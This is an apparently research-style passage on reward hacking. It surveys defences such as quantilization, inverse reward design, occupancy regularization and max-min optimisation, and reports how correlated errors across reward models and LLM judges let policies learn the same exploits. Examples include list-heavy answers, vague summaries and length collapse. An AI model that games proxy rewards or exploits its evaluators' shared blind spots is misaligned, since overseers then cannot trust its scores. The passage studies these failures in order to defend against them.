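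Several defences keep a single policy and limit how much it can exploit the proxy. One is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It starts from a trusted source of behaviour, such as imitation of people, ranks the behaviours from this source by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No behaviour becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted source, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the source's, whatever is wrong with the proxy. If the trusted source causes an accident once in 100,000 runs, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes one at most once in 10,000.

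A smaller q allows more optimisation but weakens the guarantee. If the trusted source produces proxy shares spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average true value on the curve rises from 0.37 without selection to 0.46 for the top 30%, then falls to 0.43 for the top 10% and approaches 0.40 as q goes to zero.

Inverse reward design, from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017, takes the proxy as evidence about the true reward instead of as the thing to maximise. It assumes that the designer chose a proxy that led to good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. With w̃ for the proxy weights and ψ(w̃) for the successor features that a policy trained on them has in those environments,

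Pr(the designer writes w̃, given true weights w) ∝ exp(β · w · ψ(w̃)).

Here β again describes how reliable the choice is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible w. Suppose the engineer tested the delivery robot in a warehouse without offices. Noise was never an issue there, so the proxy gives no information about the noise weights, and their distribution stays as wide as before. An agent that plans cautiously for all likely weights will choose something like the slow policy. The designer has to describe the original environment and the plausible rewards, and the calculation requires policies for many possible proxies.

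Occupancy regularization, the method of Laidlaw and colleagues (2025), uses a reference policy that already behaves acceptably. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, describe its assumption, which is that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r over the steps that the reference policy takes. Reward hacking then means ending up with a lower true value than the reference policy. The agent maximises

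v − σ · √(1 − r²) · √χ²,

where v is the proxy value, σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward over the reference policy's steps, and χ² measures how far the policy's occupancy measure d is from the reference policy's:

χ² = Σ (d(s, a) − d_ref(s, a))² / d_ref(s, a).

The division heavily penalizes behavior that is rare under the reference policy, which is where the correlation is least informative.

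### Maximising the worst case over correlated rewards

Liu and colleagues train against the worst of all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. Only the ranking of policies matters, so they scale every reward to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the reference policy's steps. Every candidate reward then has the form

r · proxy + √(1 − r²) · u,

where u is some reward that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The total change in behaviour from the reference policy has length √χ². Let g be the policy's proxy gain over the reference policy, in standard deviations. This is the part of the change that lies in the proxy's direction, so by Pythagoras' theorem the remaining part has length √(χ² − g²). In the worst case, u points directly against that remaining part. The agent therefore maximises

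r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

If r = cos θ, dividing by r gives g − tan θ · √(χ² − g²). This has the same form as an objective that Karwowski and colleagues derive for the policy with the best worst-case value over all rewards within an angle θ of the proxy. The main differences are that Liu and colleagues measure changes from a reference policy and weight them by how often that policy takes each step.

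A policy's true value is guaranteed to exceed the reference policy's by at least the value of this objective, in standard deviations of the true reward. The guarantee requires the true reward to have the assumed correlation, and it covers only policies that do only what the reference policy sometimes does. By the minimax result, a small set of policies would have no better guarantee against the same rewards.

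The cleaning robot shows how strict this is. If the roundabout policy is the reference and the four kinds of step are the state-action pairs, the proxy and the true reward have a high correlation of 0.97. The direct policy gains g = 0.04 and has χ² = 1.00, so the objective is 0.97 · 0.04 − 0.23 · 1.00 = −0.19. Because this is negative, the robot should keep to the roundabout policy. Under the actual true reward, the direct policy is also 0.19 standard deviations worse.

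Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on the tasks of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and tomato watering described earlier. They added a language model whose proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters and whose true reward was one with 8 billion. Higher values are better throughout:

| Task | True value, reference policy | True value, occupancy regularization | True value, max-min | Worst case, occupancy regularization | Worst case, max-min |
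|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin (true values in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min method had the better worst case in all five tasks, but occupancy regularization had the higher true value in three of them. The comparison gives occupancy regularization an advantage, because the strength of its penalty was set using the true reward, which nobody has in practice.

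The worst-case values are also all negative, while the reference policy would score 0 on the same scale. The max-min policies improved on the reference policy under the true reward, but the worst-case values didn't guarantee this. Liu and colleagues got positive guarantees from a version that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Its worst-case values were 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic over rewards built from the proxy's features. These values fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when they used the features of the true reward, some of which the proxy omits.

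The results depend heavily on r. Liu and colleagues report results for nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, in every task except the language model. The max-min policy had a lower true value than the reference policy in 23 of these 36 cases. For policies that gain proxy reward, a low r should only make the method more cautious, so the failures at r = 0.1 suggest that training didn't solve the problem accurately. The agent has to estimate how often it takes each step compared with the reference policy, and Liu and colleagues find that poor estimates make policies less robust.

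Getting better estimates takes more training time. The max-min method needed about 10 hours for traffic, 37 for insulin and 19 for the pandemic, compared with about 5, 7 and 14 for the original version of occupancy regularization. A designer who doesn't know r also has to repeat the training for several values of r. Labeling a sample of the reference policy's steps with the true reward would let the designer estimate r directly.

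### Combining these defences with a policy set

The defences ask for different kinds of knowledge, and several of them can produce the members of a set:

| Defence | What it needs | Main cost | Use with a policy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | A limit on the angle between proxy and true reward | Lost reward; occupancy estimates during training | Stop each member early |
| Quantilization | A trusted source of behaviour | Many samples if q is small | Draw the members from the top share |
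| Inverse reward design | The designer's original environment and a list of plausible rewards | Policies for many possible proxies | Train a member for each likely reward |
| Occupancy regularization | A reference policy and a correlation | Estimating occupancy during training | Limit each member's distance from the reference |
| Max-min | The same | Longer training, repeated if r is unknown | Keep the policies for several values of r |
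| Policy set alone | An informed selector | Training and inspecting several policies | – |

A search over r already produces a policy set. In the insulin task, Liu and colleagues used the worst-case value to choose r = 0.9, which gave a true value of −48,200. The policy for r = 0.8 reached −33,300, so a doctor who could recognise its lower health risk would have chosen better than the worst-case criterion did. In the traffic task, the gain would have been small, from −750 to −733. The set would also include policies that did worse than the reference policy, so the selector should be able to keep the reference policy.

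With quantilization, choosing among several draws weakens the guarantee. If the trusted source causes an accident once in 100,000 runs and q = 0.1, each draw has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident. The chance that at least one of ten draws would cause an accident is at most 1 in 1,000, and a selector who can't tell which one it is might pick it.

Inverse reward design fits a policy set more naturally, because the designer can use its probabilities to choose which rewards to train members for and to justify narrowing the class of rewards used to calculate regret. For the delivery robot, the designer would train members on rewards for quiet in each office, and not on rewards that penalize deliveries.

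A limit on χ² could replace or supplement the threshold α. It would keep every member away from the extremes of the proxy, and training could look for variety within the limit. A tighter limit leaves less room for variety, because the average of a feature can differ from the reference policy's average by at most √χ² times the feature's standard deviation over the reference policy's steps. The roundabout cleaning robot blocks someone in 10% of its steps, which gives a standard deviation of 0.3. With a limit of χ² = 0.25, members can block someone in at most 25% of their steps, since 0.10 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.25. This rules out the direct policy, which blocks someone in 40% of its steps, but still allows policies that never block anyone.

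## When every policy carries the same error

Choosing among policies can correct only those errors in which they differ. Suppose the delivery robot damages the floor when it brakes hard, and no sensor records the damage. P1, P2 and P3 all brake hard and do 8 units of damage each. A fourth policy, P4, brakes gently. It delivers 80 packages, makes the same noise as P3 and does no damage. For now, assume that nobody minds the noise and that the true reward is packages minus five times the damage:

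| Policy | Packages | East noise | West noise | Damage (unrecorded) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 60 |
| P2 | 98 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 58 |
| P3 | 95 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 55 |
| P4 | 80 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 80 |

With α = 0.9, the set contains P1, P2 and P3. The best of these is P1, with a value of 60. Training on the proxy alone would also have produced P1, so even a perfectly informed selector gains nothing from the set. A random draw from the set averages 57.7, which is worse than training on the proxy alone.

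Lowering α to 0.8 moves the threshold to 80 packages, and P4 just qualifies. But training may still not find it. A diversity measure based only on noise doesn't distinguish P4 from P3. If the measure also includes packages, P4 counts as different because it delivers less, but a policy that delivers 80 packages and brakes as hard as the others also counts as different. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem for language models, where a simplified proxy can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

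### Shared and individual error

Now suppose the east office also needs quiet, so the true reward is packages minus three times the east noise minus five times the damage. The proxy then overrates each policy for two reasons:

| Policy | Proxy value | Error from noise | Error from damage | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 100 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| P2 | 98 | 0 | 40 | 58 |
| P3 | 95 | 15 | 40 | 40 |

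A selector who knows the true reward picks P2 and gets 58 instead of 30. The gain of 28 is the same as it was before floor damage entered the example, and the loss of 40 remains. In general, write the error of policy i as a shared part c plus an individual part uᵢ. The best true value in the set is then

max over i of (proxy valueᵢ − c − uᵢ) = max over i of (proxy valueᵢ − uᵢ) − c.

The shared part comes out of the maximum, so no selector can reduce it.

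The part of the error that all policies share depends on the set as well as the reward. If P4 is added to the set, the damage is no longer common to all members, and a selector who sees the damage can pick P4 and get 80 − 15 = 65.

Real errors are usually neither fully shared nor fully individual. Suppose the true values of n policies each have a standard deviation of 1, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. If the values are normally distributed, the value of policy i relative to the average is

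vᵢ = √ρ · z + √(1 − ρ) · xᵢ,

where z is the same for all policies, each xᵢ belongs to one policy, and all of them are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The variance of vᵢ is ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1, as required. Here z is the luck of the whole set, for example whether the proxy happens to leave out something important. Picking the best policy doesn't change z, which is 0 on average, so the expected gain is

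cₙ · √(1 − ρ),

where cₙ is again the average maximum of n standard normal draws. With a perfect judge, the gains are:

| Policies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 | 0.25 |

At ρ = 0.9, choosing from ten policies gains 0.49, less than choosing from two independent ones. It would take about a million policies at this correlation to match the 1.54 gained by choosing from ten independent ones.

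The gain shrinks even more with a noisy judge, because the policies now differ with a variance of only 0.1 while the errors in the judge's estimates are as large as before. For the judge described earlier, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the formula for the actual gain gives 1.54 · 0.1 / √1.1 = 0.15, compared with 1.09 for independent policies.

### Why omitted attributes fall together

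A strong optimiser tends to sacrifice whatever the proxy omits, so policies trained on the same proxy often cause the same harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which a person cares about L attributes and a robot optimises a proxy that includes only J of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force the robot to trade them off, and each attribute has a minimum level.

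They prove that if the robot fully optimises the proxy and the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and score better.

The lowest level may be tolerable, so this result alone doesn't imply a disaster. For the person's utility to become arbitrarily low, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two conditions:

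1. For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

If the first condition holds, then fully optimising any incomplete proxy will lower the person's utility to any given level or below, however low that level is, provided one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. Without the first condition, this guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy. A simpler test is enough to show that the first condition holds. Each attribute must contribute separately to utility and to resource use, each extra unit must use at least some fixed amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources must fall towards zero as the attribute grows.

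The delivery robot fits this model only partly. Gentle braking takes time, so protecting the floor means delivering fewer packages. But there is a limit to how damaged a floor can get, which limits the loss. If gentle braking took no extra time, the proxy would give the robot no reason to brake hard, and policies might differ by chance in how much they damage the floor.

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best ranking has 5 of each attribute, for a total utility of 20. The proxy is based only on revenue and quality. If it is their sum and no attribute can fall below 0, maximising it gives about 7.1 each for revenue and quality and 0 for the other two, for a total utility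 of about 14.1.

A set with α = 0.9 requires revenue and quality to add up to at least 12.7. Training that varies only these two could produce the first three rankings in this table, but the last one also meets the threshold:

| Revenue | Quality | Diversity of content | Well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 9.4 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 12.7 |
| 3.3 | 9.4 | 0 | 0 | 12.7 |
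| 6.4 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 18.9 |

Giving up 10% of the proxy can therefore recover about four fifths of the lost utility, and giving up 1% can recover almost a third. The threshold leaves plenty of room for a good policy, but training does not reward policies for improving attributes that nobody recorded.

### Reward models with the same errors

Designers who learn a reward from human judgements can train several reward models and combine their scores, which is called an ensemble. The reward models share an error when they all overrate the same answers, and this misleads the choice between answers. This differs from the error policies share when the proxy overrates all of them by the same amount, which doesn't affect which policy looks best. But policies trained on different reward models will learn the same bad answers if all the reward models overrate them.

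Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested such ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times to score answers. The 25 reward models for each task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one reward model was used to pick the best of several answers, the others scored that answer lower than it did. Reward models with a different pretraining seed gave the lowest scores, so those with the same pretraining seed shared more of the errors.

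Eisenstein and colleagues then used ensembles of five reward models to pick the best of several summaries. A larger reward model compared each chosen summary with one from the original language model. At the largest size, the ensemble's choice won 90% of comparisons if the members differed in pretraining and 87.3% if they differed only in fine-tuning, while a single reward model's choice won 85.3%. Ensembles thus reduced reward hacking, but some hacks remained because all the members gave them high scores.

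Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain mathematically why larger ensembles don't remove an error that all the reward models share. They consider a policy that maximises the average score of n reward models, drawn independently from the same training process, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the process's average reward, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The individual models' errors cancel if that average is correct, but if it is biased, adding reward models only brings the policy closer to the one that optimises the biased reward.

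The number of reward models can therefore exaggerate how much information they provide. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to correct for this. If the errors of J judges have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their average score is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.5, five judges are worth 1.67, and no number of judges is worth more than 2. In one of their tests, four learned judges were worth about 1.5.

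Afrin and Shihab also compared six ways of using five judges to pick one of 32 answers to a mathematics problem. None reliably picked better answers than the plain average of the scores. Averaging helped a little, picking a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the result may not carry over to stronger models.

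### Language models that make the same mistakes

Designers also use general language models as judges and as sources of reward, so it matters whether different models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

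The similarity extends beyond factual mistakes. Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. Policies based on different language models may therefore be less varied than the models' names suggest.

The more recent *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also finds high correlations when it tests 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 estimates from different models were about as informative as 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families.

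In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so voting often failed to pick a correct answer that the group contained. A set of policies can fail in the same way when the selector shares the policies' mistakes.

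People often try to avoid shared mistakes by combining models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. They asked how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the answer is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

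If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and leaving ρ at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%. A more accurate judge can therefore help more than a more independent one.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, with up to 405 billion parameters. They read the models' judgements with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another kind of probe, the share was 8.9% across families and 8.4% within them. Joint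 errors were less common with probes (9.1%) than with the models' text answers (13.3%), but almost entirely because the probes were more accurate.

Other attempts to find independent judges have had limited success. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the correlation between two judges is about the same whether or not one company provides both. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models selected for diversity gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than equally capable groups, but the confidence intervals included zero difference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised decision model, even when instructed to avoid its suspected weaknesses.

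### Policies that learn the same bad habits

If reward models share errors, the policies trained on them probably will too, but checking this requires training the policies. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy on each of five reward models and another on their average. Three of the five policies trained to be helpful, and the one trained on the average, came to write about half of their answers as lists. In the human preference data, only about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists.

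In a summarisation task, all the policies wrote much longer summaries, and the ensemble's summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, every policy learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, perhaps because vague statements are less likely to be wrong. A selector who wanted specific summaries would have found the same problem in every policy.

In a more recent example, Li and colleagues tried seven methods of training Qwen3-4B, a language model, for both correctness and brevity. One method added the two rewards, which led to the collapse described earlier. Others included giving correctness nine times the weight of brevity, and rewarding only answers that were both correct and short. All seven led to answers with an average length of nine tokens, which are words or parts of words. A policy trained on correctness alone solved 63% of the problems in at least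 one of four attempts, but these seven policies solved only between 20% and 22%, so keeping all of them would have given a selector almost no choice.

Li and colleagues also replaced the brevity reward with one for negative final answers, to imitate a flaw in a grading program. Only about 5% of the problems had a negative answer. This time, the seven methods did not all fail together:

| Training method | Solved by Qwen3-4B | Solved by Qwen3-1.7B |
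|---|---|---|
| Correctness with nine times the weight | 62% | 4% |
| Payment only if both rewards are earned | 5% | 39% |
| The other five methods | 2–4% | 3–4% |

No single method did well for both models, but a set of all seven would have contained a reasonably good policy for each. Varying how the rewards are combined can therefore keep the policies from all sharing an error, but it didn't do so for brevity.

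Neither Eisenstein and colleagues nor Li and colleagues trained their policies to differ, so their experiments don't measure how strongly deliberately diverse policies would share an error. A diversity reward might have helped if it had encouraged differences in length or in the use of lists or numbers.

### How to detect shared error

Judges who agree can all be wrong in the same way, and Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect this shared error from the scores alone. If an answer were worse by some amount and every judge overrated it by that much more, the scores would be the same, and so would anything calculated from them. Disagreement between judges reveals only their individual errors. The same applies to policies, because the recorded features of P1, P2 and P3 are the same whether or not the policies damage the floor.

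Watching the policies may not reveal the problem either if the selector compares them only with each other. If three robots work in three corridors for a month and all the floors look equally worn, an inspector may think the wear is normal. Comparing them with a corridor that had no robot would expose the damage. A selector should therefore compare the policies with something outside the set, such as a human courier or the corridors before the robots arrived. Eisenstein and colleagues found the excess of lists by comparing the policies' answers with the preference data, but they first had to notice the pattern by hand.

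Errors in an outside measurement can look like errors the judges share. Suppose an engineer calculates each judge's error by subtracting an inspector's rating from the judge's score. If the inspector mistakenly rates a run too low, all the judges appear to overrate it. Afrin and Shihab show how to remove this effect with two outside measurements whose mistakes are independent. The engineer calculates the judges' errors once with each measurement, then takes the covariance between the two sets of errors, so that the independent mistakes cancel on average. A floor scanner and a repair bill would be a better pair than two similar language models, which may make the same mistakes.

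Afrin and Shihab tried to guarantee a limit on the judges' errors on mathematics problems, but with 80 pairs of answers the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

An easier way to test automated judges is to look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a pair of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing which claim is false. To test judges of robot behavior, an engineer could ask whether run A was gentler on the floor than run B, and then whether B was gentler than A.

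This test gives only a lower limit on the number of shared errors. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. The test finds those 6 errors and misses the other 4. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that it detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the dataset. The test can miss almost all the errors of a very consistent judge, because a judge that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one never contradicts itself.

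Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to rank the claims that both models accepted by how likely they were to be false. Given one false and one true claim, guessing would rank the false one higher 50% of the time. The detector did so 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only about 65% of the time on new kinds, where designers most need to find shared errors.

### How to reduce shared error

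The most direct remedy is to record more features. If the engineer installs a sensor for floor damage, P3 and P4 differ by 8 units on the new feature, and the engineer can distinguish them with a diversity measure that includes it. The engineer doesn't need to know how much the damage matters, because the selector can decide that later.

When designers can't name the missing feature, they can vary the source of the reward. One policy could train on packages per hour, another on ratings from people in the building, and a third on a reward that a separate team wrote without seeing the first. The evidence from language models suggests that superficial differences, such as a new random seed for fine-tuning or a different provider, often aren't enough, so the sources should be likely to fail for different reasons. A repair bill and a visitor's rating probably share fewer errors than two visitors'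 ratings.

Some useful policies may fall below the threshold α. Lowering α for the whole set would enlarge the region that training has to cover, so it may be more efficient to keep α = 0.9 for most members and reserve one or two places for exceptions, such as policies whose training was stopped early or a trusted reference policy.

Suppose floor damage matters with probability p. A selector who finds out in time can pick P1 and get 100 if it doesn't matter, or pick P4 and get 80 instead of P1's 60 if it does. Keeping P4 in the set is therefore worth 20p packages on average, or 2 packages if p is 10%. A selector who never finds out should pick P4 only if p is above 50%.

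The selector also has to see what the proxy omits. If damage does matter, the outcomes are:

| Policies in the set | Selector sees packages and noise | Selector also sees damage |
|---|---|---|
| P1, P2, P3 | 60 | 60 |
| P1, P2, P3, P4 | 60 | 80 |

A better set and a better selector each help only when combined with the other, except that a selector who sees the damage and has only P1, P2 and P3 can reject all three and ask for new training. If training then uses this selector's feedback for many rounds, a different person should make the final choice because, according to Wang and colleagues, policies and their evaluators often end up with the same blind spots as they adapt to each other.

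Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest training the robot to leave every attribute omitted from the proxy at its initial level. If the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

They also suggest updating the proxy regularly, each time choosing the attributes for which extra resources currently add the most utility. They prove that this improves the person's situation at each step if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough between updates, and if the attributes in the proxy are strictly more valuable at the margin than those left out. If the robot can waste resources without limit, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

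In the delivery robot example, the engineer could update the proxy after the first inspection of the floor. If the update adds damage with its true weight, P4 has the highest proxy value of the four policies, at 80. With α = 0.9, the threshold is 72, which excludes P1, P2 and P3.
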